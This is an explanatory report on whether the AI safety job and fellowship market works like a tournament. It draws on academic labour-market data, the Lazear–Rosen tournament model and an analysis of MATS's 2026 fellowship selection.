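# Is AI safety hiring a tournament? A comparison with the academic faculty market

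## The two job markets and the argument from one to the other

AI safety is the field of research, policy and support work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many more people apply for its jobs and training places than get them, and people in and around the field often liken this to academic science, where many PhD holders compete for few permanent posts. The comparison is with the faculty market, in which universities hire researchers into tenured or tenure-track posts. Some call both markets tournaments, meaning contests in which a number of prizes fixed in advance goes to the highest-ranked contestants, however good the rest are. If the comparison holds, anyone thinking of entering AI safety should expect poor odds, and organisations that recruit more entrants may be harming them.

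### The academic ladder

A university research career usually begins with a PhD, several years of supervised research that end in a dissertation. In the sciences, the university typically waives tuition and pays a modest stipend in return for teaching, or a professor pays the student from a research grant. FASEB's *Washington Update*, published by a federation of American biology societies, reports that federal agencies directly supported about 14% of graduate students (including master's students) in science, engineering and health in 2024.

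In many fields, the next step is a postdoc. *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, the yearly report of the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), defines a postdoc as a temporary position mainly for further education and training in research. A senior researcher's grant commonly pays the salary, so the job lasts about as long as the grant. Some people hold two or three postdocs in a row.

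The next step is a tenure-track post, usually as an assistant professor. It is a probation, often of six or seven years, that the university pays for out of its regular budget. At the end the university either lets the person go or grants tenure, an appointment that it can end only for serious misconduct or in a financial emergency.

Tenure explains why openings are scarce. A tenured professor may stay for thirty years, so administrators closely limit how many such appointments they approve. A department normally gets permission to search when somebody retires, resigns or fails to get tenure, or when the administration agrees to pay for an extra post. The number of good candidates that year has little effect. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Department chairs brace for ripple effects from faculty hiring freeze* (2025), Brown University faced a $46 million deficit and said it would limit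 faculty growth to 1%. It then cancelled searches already under way in five departments, including Classics and Urban Studies, for reasons unrelated to the candidates' work.

### How many PhD holders reach a faculty post

US universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in the 2024 academic year. Of these graduates, 52,265 told the government's annual census what they would do next, and NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* gives the breakdown. Some 42.4% had a definite job other than a postdoc; 40.9% of those jobs were in academia, and 43.0% of the academic jobs were on the tenure track. Multiplied together, these shares come to about 7.5%, or roughly 3,900 people who went straight from the PhD to a tenure-track post. The same arithmetic gives very different results by field:

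| Field of doctorate, 2024 | Going to a postdoc | Going to a job in industry or business | Going straight to a tenure-track post | Still seeking work or study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 27.8% | 16.6% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Computer and information sciences | 19.6% | 35.6% | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Engineering | 25.1% | 31.7% | 3.1% | 28.3% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 41.2% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 30.6% |
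| Physical sciences | 37.1% | 21.3% | 1.2% | 31.1% |
| Social sciences | 22.7% | 8.7% | 14.9% | 23.0% |

(The industry and tenure-track columns are products of the published percentages.)

These are plans at graduation, so they understate how many people eventually get faculty posts, especially in biology and physics, where a postdoc normally comes first. The share of all employed PhD holders in such posts is a better guide. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions* lists 155,100 people in tenured posts and another 48,750 on the tenure track in 2023. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation* gives the total employed as 908,700. So about 22% of employed American science, engineering and health PhDs held a tenured or tenure-track post. The share was roughly a quarter among those a decade or more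 past the doctorate. These figures exclude the humanities and do not distinguish people who wanted a faculty post and failed to get one from people who never applied.

That gap in the data matters when deciding who counts as a winner or a loser. In 2004, 56% of new PhDs with a definite US job other than a postdoc were going into academia. By 2024 the share was 40%, according to NCSES. In computer science it fell from 53% to 28%. Some of the PhDs who took jobs outside academia will have given up on it, but in the table above, computer science is also the field where companies hire the most PhDs relative to its size, and it would be odd to call all of them failed academics. A biologist on a third postdoc is closer to what people usually have in mind when they warn of the academic precedent. Much technical AI safety work draws on computer science, so the choice of academic discipline affects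 the comparison.

A shrinking share of American academics hold secure posts. The AAUP, the American professors' association, reports that 31.8% of faculty members held full-time tenured or tenure-track appointments in autumn 2023, down from 53.1% in autumn 1987. This doesn't necessarily mean there are fewer such posts, because the share would also fall if universities added part-time and fixed-term teachers faster. Older figures on recent graduates are more relevant. The National Science Board's *Employed SEH doctorate recipients holding tenured and tenure-track appointments at academic institutions* (2018) shows that the share of science, engineering and health PhDs in such posts less than three years after their doctorate fell from 18.1% in 1993 to 14.4% in 2015, with ups and downs in between. In the life sciences, it fell from 9.0% to 5.0%.

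Since 2025, cuts to federal research money and other shocks have made hiring worse in several disciplines. Cawley, Perlman and colleagues (2025) surveyed department chairs that autumn for *Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments*. Of the departments that responded, 29.7% were under a faculty hiring freeze, and most of those chairs did not expect it to lift in time for the coming season. Departments expected to hire an average of 0.52 assistant professors, down from 0.69 the year before and 0.81 the year before that. The fall was steeper in departments that grant PhDs, from about 1.24 to 0.66 over the same two years. However, only a third of the chairs contacted replied, and the latest figures are forecasts while the earlier ones are actual hires.

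Other disciplines had a similar year. The American Historical Association listed 425 positions in 2024–25, 16% fewer than the year before, with a 20% drop in tenured and tenure-track ones. In psychology, tenure-track openings fell about as much in 2025 as in the first pandemic year, according to a count by Mark Thornton of Dartmouth reported in The Transmitter's *Securing the academic pipeline amid uncertain U.S. funding climate*. The decline in political science was milder. Postings in the first half of 2026 were below those of 2025, but the American Political Science Association's *2026 6 Month eJobs Report* attributes most of the shortfall to jobs off the tenure track, and postings in May and June were higher than a year earlier.

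By contrast, a large survey by the college human-resources association CUPA-HR found that the number of tenure-track faculty rose 7% in 2025, the biggest increase since at least 2016 (Higher Ed Dive, 2026). The two sets of figures can both be right, because a 2025 headcount includes people chosen in searches that began a year or more earlier, whereas job advertisements and chairs' plans concern people not yet hired. Tenure also keeps headcounts up after searches have stopped. For somebody finishing a PhD now, the advertisements are probably the better guide.

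### Who employs people in AI safety

AI safety has no single ladder of this kind, and its employers differ in who pays and in what they can promise.

Leading AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have safety teams, which they fund from the same investment and revenue as the rest of the company. A post opens when managers decide to fund one. Nonprofit research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, rely heavily on philanthropy. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, runs a job board and encourages people to enter this field, so it has a stake in how the job market looks.) Governments also employ people at bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which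 are publicly funded and whose staff numbers depend on ministers and legislatures.

The two markets overlap at universities. A professor who works on AI safety and leads a group of doctoral students and postdocs is part of the faculty market, so a student who wants that kind of job faces the odds set out above. Student societies such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team introduce undergraduates and graduate students to the subject but employ few or no people.

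Other organisations bring people into the field through courses, events, shared offices and training programmes. Many of their staff are generalists, who work in operations, programme management, field-building or organisational leadership rather than research. These employers can be very small. BlueDot Impact has a team of seven, though 80,000 Hours reports that its courses have reached more than 7,000 people.

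Between study and a job, junior researchers often do a fellowship, a fixed-term training place in which they work under a mentor, usually for about three months. MATS is a leading research fellowship. Would-be policy specialists apply to programmes such as those run by Horizon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms. Funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy support projects of this sort. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations in the field, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows and about 300 others in 2026, though this may count some people twice, since a person can do two fellowships in a year. By comparison, 80,000 Hours counted a little over a thousand people working full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2025.

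A fellowship plays roughly the same role as a postdoc in the sciences. It is temporary and provides evidence of ability, and most people take it hoping to get a longer position. But it is far shorter, and people may start one before a PhD, after a PhD, or from an unrelated job. It also doesn't lead to anything quite like tenure. Outside universities, the usual prize is an ordinary staff job, which may end if a funder loses interest or a company reorganises. Anyone who calls AI safety a tournament therefore has to say whether they mean the contest for fellowship places or the one for jobs, because the two have different judges and may have very different odds.

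### The argument from precedent

The argument is that academia shows what happens when a field trains more people than it can employ, and that AI safety is heading the same way. Stated more carefully, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Applicants for AI safety posts and fellowships far outnumber the places.
2. Employers and programmes give the places to the best-ranked applicants, however good the others are.
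3. The number of places does not respond to the number of people able to do the work.
4. Preparing for the contest is costly, and the preparation is of little use elsewhere.

Conclusion: most entrants lose and have little to show for it, and recruiting more people makes this worse.

Each premise has some support in the academic market. Search committees rank candidates and make the first offer to the top one, budgets and retirements fix the number of searches, and a PhD followed by a postdoc or two can take up most of a person's twenties and early thirties. The premise that a doctorate is of little use outside the university is more doubtful, at least in computer science and engineering, where about a third of new PhDs go straight to companies.

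Each premise supports a different part of the argument about AI safety, and the conclusion needs all of them. Long queues alone prove little, since a popular employer can have hundreds of applicants and still be unable to fill the post. If employers apply a hiring bar, a minimum standard for each candidate, instead of ranking candidates, they will leave a post empty when nobody meets the standard. There can then be many applicants and unfilled posts at the same time, and one more able entrant may fill a vacancy without displacing anybody. If the number of posts grows because able people found new organisations or persuade funders to pay for more posts, the warning against recruitment loses most of its force, although the individual may still face a long wait. And if people can take what they learned in a fellowship to a good job elsewhere, many will still be disappointed, but they will lose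 a few months rather than a career.

People with direct knowledge of the hiring disagree about which picture is right. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* is by someone who failed to get an AI safety job in 2022 and later ran hiring at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It describes a market with far more good applicants than positions, where the best fit gets the job and employers can choose people who will contribute almost from the first day, while other industries would expect to spend months training them. This fits well with the premise about ranking, but it is one person's experience and several years old in a fast-growing field. The account from 80,000 Hours sounds much more like a hiring bar. It holds that only a small fraction of a large pool usually has what employers want, that those few tend to receive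 several offers, and that organisations may fail to hire anyone, particularly for senior posts.

Both accounts might be accurate, but for different jobs or different years. Any of the four premises could be true of universities but not of AI safety, or true only of junior research posts. The following sections test each premise separately.

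## What makes a labour market a tournament

Economists took the idea of a tournament from a theory of pay. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why a company might triple someone's salary on the day it promotes them from vice-president to president, even though their skills haven't tripled. They argued that the salary is a prize, offered to make people work harder in the years before the promotion, so it need not match what the new president produces.

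### Two workers and two prizes

The simplest version of their model has one employer and two equally able workers.

1. The employer announces two prizes, W1 for the winner and a smaller one, W2, for the loser.
2. Each worker decides how much effort to make, without knowing what the other will do. Effort covers anything that raises expected output, and Lazear and Rosen were thinking mainly of skills that people acquire when young. Each extra unit of effort costs the worker more than the last.
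3. Each worker's output turns out to be effort plus luck, a random amount that averages zero and that nobody controls.
4. The employer pays W1 to whoever produced more. The margin of victory makes no difference.

Both contestants get at least W2, so they compete only for the prize gap, W1 − W2. The benefit to a worker of one more unit of effort is therefore the prize gap multiplied by the resulting increase in the chance of winning.

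If the two workers make the same effort, luck alone separates them, and a little more effort changes the result only when their luck is almost equal. Let g be the probability density of the difference between one worker's luck and the other's. Its value at zero, g(0), measures how likely a near tie is, and one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about that much. Workers stop adding effort when the gain from the next unit equals its cost, C′:

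(W1 − W2) · g(0) = C′(effort)

Suppose each worker's luck follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Then g(0) is 1/(2 × 10 × √π), or about 0.028. With a prize gap of 100, one more unit of effort adds about 2.8 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is worth about 2.8. Each worker adds effort until the next unit would cost that much. If the standard deviation of luck doubles to 20, g(0) falls to about 0.014 and workers stop when the next unit costs about 1.4. The employer would have to raise the prize gap to 200 to restore the original effort.

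Adding the same amount to both prizes affects whether people enter the contest, but not how hard they work once in it. Widening the gap between the prizes makes both workers work harder, which raises output, but each still wins half the time because the rival responds to the same incentive.

In the model, competition between firms limits the gap. A firm that sets it too wide drives its workers to spend more on preparation than the results are worth, and a rival can hire them away by offering a smaller gap. This pushes the gap towards V/g(0), where V is the value of one unit of output. In the example, 100 is the right gap if a unit is worth about 2.8. Lazear and Rosen compare the contest to a bet. Each worker receives the value of his or her expected output, plus or minus a stake of 50, and the winner takes both stakes. The employer keeps none of the money. If workers don't mind risk, the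 contest produces exactly as much effort as paying them for each unit of output.

An employer might still prefer a contest because it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. Firms typically pay salespeople by results because sales are easy to count, but the contribution of a would-be chief executive is hard to measure. Comparing workers also cancels out any luck they share, such as a bad year for the firm or a supervisor who marks everyone harshly.

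### From the company to the laboratory

Freeman, Weinstein and colleagues (2001), in *The Disconnect Between Scientific Progress and Career Progression*, applied this model to university careers in the biosciences. The prizes include an independent research career, tenure, a named chair and scientific fame. Small differences in performance can lead to large differences in reward, for example when one group completes a key experiment a week before another.

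Some of Freeman and colleagues' evidence fits the tournament model better than the rest. In the 1990s, the median bioscientist took 8.0 years to complete a PhD after starting the programme, and the median time in postdoctoral training was 3.8 years. People therefore worked for years at low pay before they knew whether they would get a permanent post. Nearly a third of PhD biologists worked at least 60 hours a week, compared with 24% of other PhD scientists. Freeman and colleagues also found that working five more hours a week was associated with about one more publication, and each publication with about 0.9% more salary. This last finding is weak support for a tournament, because the same pattern would appear if employers simply paid people for each paper.

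In Lazear and Rosen's model, an employer designs the contest and bears the cost if the design is bad, but nobody designed the academic contest. The head of a laboratory decides how many students and postdocs to take on, the university decides how many professors to appoint, and government agencies pay for much of the research. A laboratory head gains from another postdoc's work even if there will never be a faculty post for that person. One told Freeman and colleagues that three postdocs working all the time had a better chance of publishing first than two who took weekends off.

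The forces that limit the prize gap in the model are also weaker here. In the model, a firm whose contest is too harsh loses workers to its rivals. Laboratories short of students or postdocs at home could recruit abroad, or their departments could lower admission standards, so poor prospects did not have to reduce the number of contestants. The model also assumes that people know the prizes and the rules before they enter, but when Freeman and colleagues contacted ten leading biology departments, none had job placement data available. Three tracked their graduates' careers for grant reports but treated the results as confidential.

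So Lazear and Rosen's result that a tournament can be as efficient as paying by output does not carry over to academia, though their account of how a prize affects effort may still be right. Anyone who calls the faculty market a tournament as a warning is using their account of effort without the efficiency result.

Companies and universities also differ in who pays the losers. In the company, the losing vice-president stays on the payroll and receives W2. A university pays a rejected applicant nothing, so W2 is the applicant's outside option, the best work they can get elsewhere. Two people who lose the same faculty search can therefore face very different prize gaps. Some of the reforms that Freeman and colleagues proposed would narrow the gap without adding professorships. They suggested paying a new postdoc, say, 75% of a starting professor's salary, and funding posts for scientists who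 want to do research without running a laboratory.

### Five conditions

Each step of the model gives a condition that one can check in a real labour market.

1. Somebody fixes the number of prizes beforehand. The employer does not add a post because this year's applicants are unusually good. "Fixed" only makes sense over some period, since few employers can create a post overnight and most could create one within ten years. The period that matters is how far ahead contestants have to commit themselves. For a future professor that is most of a decade, but for someone applying for a three-month training place it may be a few weeks.

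2. Rank decides who gets them. The same application can succeed one year and fail the next because of who else applied. It also follows that when everyone improves, nobody's chances do. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models admission to PhD programmes this way. If AI tools help all applicants produce stronger-looking work and the number of places stays the same, any given piece of evidence buys a smaller chance of admission. The paper is a theoretical exercise, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how large the effect is.

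3. The prize gap is large. For predicting effort, the right comparison is with luck: if the standard deviation in the example above were 100, a gap of 100 would hardly be worth competing for. For somebody choosing a career, it is more useful to compare the gap with the cost of entering. Security and standing count as well as pay, which makes the gap hard to measure and means that two people may value it differently.

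4. Contestants pay before they know the result. The payment can be years on a low stipend, a move to another city or a week of unpaid work tests. Uncertainty is essential here. If everyone could see at the outset who would win, the others would have no reason to prepare, and Lazear and Rosen note that their contest works only when chance plays a significant part.

5. Losers keep little of what they paid for. In the model, the loser gets W2 whatever his or her effort, so all the preparation is wasted from that person's point of view. Outside employers may value it, as companies do in computer science, so someone can miss out on a large prize without having wasted the training. This is why the fifth condition needs a separate check from the third.

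In this report, a market is a tournament if it meets the first two conditions. The other three determine how much it hurts to lose. A village baking competition meets the first two, but losing it does little harm.

The number of applicants doesn't determine whether a labour market is a tournament. Two people competing for one post are enough, and a market can attract many applicants for several other reasons.

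### Other explanations for a crowd of applicants

The closest alternative is a hiring bar. Lazear and Rosen consider a version in which the employer compares each worker's output with a fixed standard and pays more to anyone who beats it. They show that this can create the same incentives as a contest. It is also less risky for the worker, provided the employer can measure output accurately, because only the worker's own luck affects the result. In the example above, if the standard is set so that each worker reaches it half the time, a pay gap of 100 would make it worth adding effort until the next unit cost about 4.0, compared with 2.8 in the contest.

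The contest always has exactly one winner, whereas under the fixed standard one worker's success doesn't reduce the other's chance of passing. If their luck is independent, both pass a quarter of the time and both fail a quarter of the time.

In practice, a tournament is easy to confuse with hiring against a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen point out that employers often can't tell whether someone's work is satisfactory without comparing it with other people's, so an employer may base its standard on the applicants. Contests also tend to develop entrance requirements. If workers know their own ability and firms don't, weaker workers will want to enter the contest with the strongest workers, where the prizes are better, and firms will ask for credentials to keep them out. Many employers therefore set a minimum standard and rank the applicants who meet it.

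A job can also attract many applicants because it is better than the alternatives. *Job Queues and Wages* (Holzer, Katz and Krueger, 1991) starts with a model in which workers are identical, each applies for one job, and employers choose among applicants at random. People apply for the better job until the lower odds of getting it cancel out its advantage, so a job worth twice as much as another draws twice as many applicants per opening. In a 1982 survey of American employers, openings at exactly the minimum wage attracted more applicants than jobs paying slightly more or slightly less. The likely reason is that the law held pay above what these employers needed to offer, and they had not fully offset this by making the jobs worse in other ways.

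A job queue can grow very long even when the jobs don't require rare skills. According to New Lines Magazine, 18.7 million people applied for Indian central government jobs between 2021 and 2022, and the government hired 38,850, or about one in 480. Some young people spend years applying. Competitive exams for these jobs rank the candidates, so a queue can also be a tournament. It is therefore useful to ask how much of a person's eventual success comes from getting better and how much from waiting. Holzer and colleagues also warn that unqualified people may apply for well-paid jobs, which can make a market appear to have a queue when it has none.

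Rosen also described the superstar market in 1981. A singer can sell a recording to a million people for little more than it costs to sell it to a thousand, and listeners don't regard two mediocre recordings as a substitute for one good one. A slightly better singer may then earn many times as much. Each performer's income depends on the audience they attract, not on a fixed set of prizes. Science works a little like this, since everyone can read the best paper. But very unequal earnings are poor evidence for the theory. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that they can arise in markets without the features Rosen described, and that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings.

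Finally, employers may lack something that new staff need to be useful. *Who Gets Hired?* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) gives the example of a school that already has a teacher in every classroom and gains little by hiring another. In the extreme case, output is Q = min[x, θy], so the scarcer input determines the total and more of the other adds nothing. In a research group, x could be the number of junior researchers, y the number of supervisors and θ the number of juniors each supervisor can direct. If three supervisors can each direct four juniors, the group can use twelve. A thirteenth adds nothing, however talented, while a fourth supervisor would make room for four more. Rejected applicants might reasonably feel they had lost a tournament, but funding more junior salaries would not help them.

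### One more funded post

The best single test for telling these apart is whether the employer would immediately fill one more funded post from the existing applicants. This separates a shortage of posts from a shortage of people. Distinguishing a tournament from a queue, or a hiring bar from a lack of supervisors, requires a second test.

| Description | What limits hiring | Would the employer fill one more funded post at once? | Second test |
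|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | The number of posts | Yes, with the next person on the list | Could a rejected applicant have won against weaker rivals? |
| Hiring bar | The number of people who meet the standard | No, because anyone who meets it already has an offer | When two good people turn up instead of one, does the employer hire both? |
| Queue for good jobs | The number of posts, which offer more than applicants can get elsewhere | Yes, with almost anyone in line | Do people get in by waiting, without getting any better? |
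| Superstar market | The audience each person can attract | The question hardly applies, because a post does not bring an audience | When a star leaves, does the income disappear instead of passing to a successor? |
| Shortage of supervisors | The number of senior staff | No, or only with a loss of quality | Would one more supervisor open several junior places? |

The extra post has to be the same kind of job, with the same pay and the same standard. Lazear and colleagues show why with a model in which each firm has one difficult job and one easy job, and interviews two people. If both are too weak for the difficult job, the firm gives the easy one to the better of them, rejects the other and leaves the difficult job empty. A second easy job would go to the rejected applicant, but a second difficult job would also stay empty. The firm's complaint that it can't find staff and the rejected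 applicant's complaint that there are no jobs can therefore both be true.

An employer's own answer may also be unreliable. Any employer can easily say "we would hire more good people if we could find them", and a manager asking for a bigger budget has a reason to say that good candidates are available and only money is short. Better evidence is whether the employer has left funded posts empty, and what it did the last time it received money for an extra one. Even if an employer clearly would fill an extra post with a good candidate, that shows only that money or permission limits its hiring now, while the first condition requires that limit to last.

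### A faculty search, a residency match and a start-up

Suppose a history department has permission to hire one assistant professor. It receives many applications, interviews a few people and makes an offer to its first choice. If the dean then paid for a second post in the same subject, the department could probably fill it from the same shortlist. Committees sometimes decide to hire nobody, so they also have a hiring bar, but in a crowded discipline it seldom determines the outcome. In a laboratory science, the dean would also have to provide space and equipment for the second professor.

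The second test also suggests a tournament, since the runner-up might well have won in a weaker year. Lazear and colleagues mention academia as a market where such bad luck may have lasting effects, because hiring happens only at scheduled times and a loser can't try again next week. Candidates have also already spent years training, and how much of that training a loser can use elsewhere depends on the discipline.

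Medical residency is less clear-cut. In the United States, a new doctor normally needs a residency, a period of paid hospital training, before practising independently. A national match allocates most residencies. Applicants and programmes rank each other, listing only those they would accept, and an algorithm pairs them. The ranking resembles a tournament, but a programme can leave an applicant off its list and risk having an empty place.

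NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), from the organisation that runs the match, lists 41,126 first-year posts, of which 38,354 were filled. Fierce Healthcare's *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that 48,050 applicants submitted a ranking. So about 9,700 applicants did not get a first-year post, while about 2,800 posts went unfilled. The risk of missing out was much lower for final-year students in MD programmes, 93.5% of whom matched, so most of those without a post came from other groups, such as doctors trained abroad.

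The result of the one-more-post test depends on the specialty. Medical Economics (2026) reports that programmes combining internal medicine and pediatrics filled all 404 of their places, so they would probably have filled one more. In family medicine, 899 of 5,491 places were empty, and an extra one might only have added to the number of empty places. A popular hospital could perhaps have filled the extra place, but quite possibly by taking someone from a less popular hospital.

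The answer can also change quickly. Emergency medicine filled 81.8% of its places in 2023, 97.9% in 2025 and 95.6% in 2026, according to the AMA's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026). In 2023 the specialty looked short of acceptable applicants, but by 2025 it looked much more like one short of places. Timing also matters within a single year. After the main match, eligible applicants without a post can enter a supplemental round that offers nearly all the empty places (NRMP, 2026). Some posts are therefore unfilled for only a few days, and "at once" has to allow for that.

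A hypothetical start-up has money for ten engineers and hires anyone who passes a one-day work test. Four hundred people apply and six pass. Four posts stay empty, so money for an eleventh engineer would not lead to another hire. The start-up is applying a hiring bar rather than running a tournament, even though it accepts only 1.5% of applicants.

Now suppose an investor pulls out and the company can afford only three engineers. The same six people pass the test, but the company has to rank them and reject three who are good enough. It would hire a fourth immediately if it had the money. The hiring bar has become a tournament, although the applicants and the test are the same as before. It is a mild tournament, because the losers have given up only a day and can use their skills elsewhere. An outsider who knew only the acceptance rate would see it fall from 1.5% to 0.75%, but couldn't tell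 that three applicants were now rejected for lack of posts while the other 394 were still rejected for failing the test.

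## What the number of applicants shows

The second condition for a tournament is that rank decides who gets a place. People who think AI safety meets this condition usually point to how many applicants its programmes turn away. The MATS fellowship is the best place to check, because an analysis of its summer 2026 selection tracks applicants through each stage.

The overview, MATS (2026), summarises 31 short analyses, labelled from A1 on. It lists no author or publisher, but it uses application files and mentors' ratings that an outsider would be unlikely to have. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* also credits a Sanyu with spotting a fault in the application form, and a staff profile, MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, says he runs the application process. So MATS was almost certainly examining its own selection to plan the next round. MATS benefits if its selection looks sound, though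 several of the findings are unflattering.

The figures below come from MATS's tables, which are more reliable than the text around them. The text of *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a shrinking share of applicants with doctorates, but the table shows the share rising from 20% to 28% over four rounds, then dropping to 8% in a 2026 column that adds up to only about 75%. In part C8, on former fellows, the text concludes that they credit the programme with connections and a stronger CV more than with skills, but skills come first in the table.

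### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applicants first described their background and motivation, and an AI model screened out those who clearly fell short. AI then scored the rest using rubrics. In the largest track, empirical research, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. Those who got through applied to particular mentors or groups of mentors, who could set a work test or interview applicants before ranking the people they wanted. MATS made offers to those at the top of the lists and put the others on a waiting list.

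The stage totals in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* divide the applicants as follows:

| Outcome | People | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Out at the first screen | 212 | A minimum standard |
| Out on the scores | 1,187 | Rank, down to a number that mentors could review |
| Finalist, but no test or interview | 285 | Mentors' reading of the application |
| Tested or interviewed, but on no group's list | 330 | Mentors' judgement after a closer look |
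| Ranked by at least one group, then waitlisted | 63 | The number of places |
| Offered a place | 126 | |

The 63 people on the waiting list are the clearest evidence of a tournament. At least one mentor group had ranked each of them, and MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* notes that the size of the cohort limits how many people get offers but not how many are ranked. The 63 were a third of the 189 people ranked, and some of them would have become fellows if their rivals had been weaker. However, a group may rank a few people it would accept only reluctantly.

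It is less clear why 615 of the 804 finalists were on nobody's list. The 330 whom mentors had tested or interviewed seem to have fallen short of a hiring bar, but their absence from the lists doesn't prove it. A mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank a twentieth applicant, however good. The evidence is weaker still for the 285 whom no group tested or interviewed. The total is also uncertain, because MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 finalists without explaining the difference from 804. That count would leave 870 finalists unranked.

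According to the same part, 108 people accepted an offer, 12 fewer than the planned number of fellows, even though there was a waiting list. Later offers may have filled the remaining places, or the people on the waiting list may have suited mentors who had no places left. Each place comes with a particular mentor, so the fellowship is closer to dozens of small contests than to one contest for 120 places.

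MATS cut by far the largest group of applicants based on their scores. It kept roughly the top 600 in the empirical track, plus people from the other tracks, so that mentors would have a manageable number of applications to read. It did not present this cut as a test of who could do the work. This is selection by rank, but the limit was reviewers' time, not the number of fellowships. At least a few applicants below the cutoff were good enough for somebody. Of the 14 people cut at this stage who had trained with Neel Nanda, one of the mentors, 57% still ended up on a list, mostly through a separate process that he runs.

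### The acceptance rate since 2022

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By its own count, the rate was 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, it made offers to 126 people, or 5.7% of applicants. On these figures, the acceptance rate fell nearly eightfold in three years and then rose slightly.

The last two figures have different numerators and denominators. In 2025 applicants had to complete MATS's pre-application and then separate applications to groups of mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, who were 4.3% of everyone who completed the first stage (which implies about 2,300 people) and 6.7% of the 1,454 who completed the whole application. The 2026 rate counts offers rather than fellows. It is 4.9% if we count only the 108 people who accepted.

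2026 was a little easier than 2025 by one denominator and clearly harder by the other. The first comparison is probably fairer, because the 2,203 applicants in 2026 include people who went no further than the first form. If so, the number of people applying hardly changed between the two summers, although completed applications appear to have risen by half.

Differences in counting probably don't explain most of the fall in the acceptance rate since 2022. Partway through the fall, when the rate was about 15%, Ryan Kidd, one of the programme's directors, wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers. If he was right, places were already scarce, although he helps run a training programme and so has reason to think that more people deserve training.

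Other fellowships have similar acceptance rates. Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London with about 25 places, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%.

### Why applications overstate the competition

A 3% acceptance rate would mean that 97 in 100 people end up with nothing only if each person applied once, to one programme.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 50 places. Each fellowship receives 1,000 applications and accepts 5%. But there are 500 places in total, so if nobody takes two, half of the applicants get one. At an acceptance rate of 3%, the roughly 2,000 research places expected across the field in 2026 would mean about 67,000 applications. There seems to be no count of how many people would submit them, and without one nobody can work out an applicant's odds of getting into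 at least one fellowship. When several fellowships make offers to the same few people, those people turn some down, which may be why 18 MATS offers had not been accepted.

About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, so they appear in the totals for at least two rounds. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants and 6.2% of the new ones. Among finalists in the empirical track, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%.

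The obvious explanation is that people improve between attempts, but it may also be that mainly the near-misses try again, or that a second application is better written because the person has seen the form before. These explanations can't be separated using the data, since MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they got. If improvement is the main reason, people don't get in simply by waiting. In any case, the chance of getting in eventually is higher than the rate for a single round.

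Finally, applying now takes little time. MATS advertised its autumn 2026 application as taking only one or two hours, and Pivotal shortened its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. A shorter form saves applicants time, but it also brings in more people with little chance, so the acceptance rate falls without anybody's prospects getting worse. Something similar has happened in the faculty market, where central websites made it much easier to apply for economics posts and departments now have to screen many more candidates.

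AI tools reduce the effort further. MATS forbids applicants to use language models unless a form or test explicitly allows it, and it ran the 2026 answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written. According to MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants whose text it could check, or 37%. Some flags will be wrong, particularly for people writing in a second language who used AI only to correct their English.

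This can't account for much of the low acceptance rate. Removing all 772 flagged applicants, and assuming none of them received an offer, would raise the rate only from 5.7% to 8.8%. In fact, some flagged applicants did well. On the question with the widest coverage, mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer looked AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human.

### What a rejection means

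A contest that ranks people strictly can still rank them badly. MATS can partly check how well it ranks applicants, because mentors later rate the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measured how much of the variation in those ratings the applications could explain. The share was 8% among 57 fellows in one round, 34% among 67 in the next and 26% among 55 in the third. The text gives it as below 25% in every round, which contradicts the last two figures.

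The raw percentages overstate how informative the applications were. The last two calculations appear to have used nine facts about each person, such as education and reviewers' scores, and nine columns of random numbers would appear to explain about 14% of the variation among 67 people. The standard correction for this reduces 34% to about 23%, 26% to about 12%, and 8% to almost nothing. A quarter is therefore a reasonable upper estimate, but only after this correction, which MATS doesn't seem to have made.

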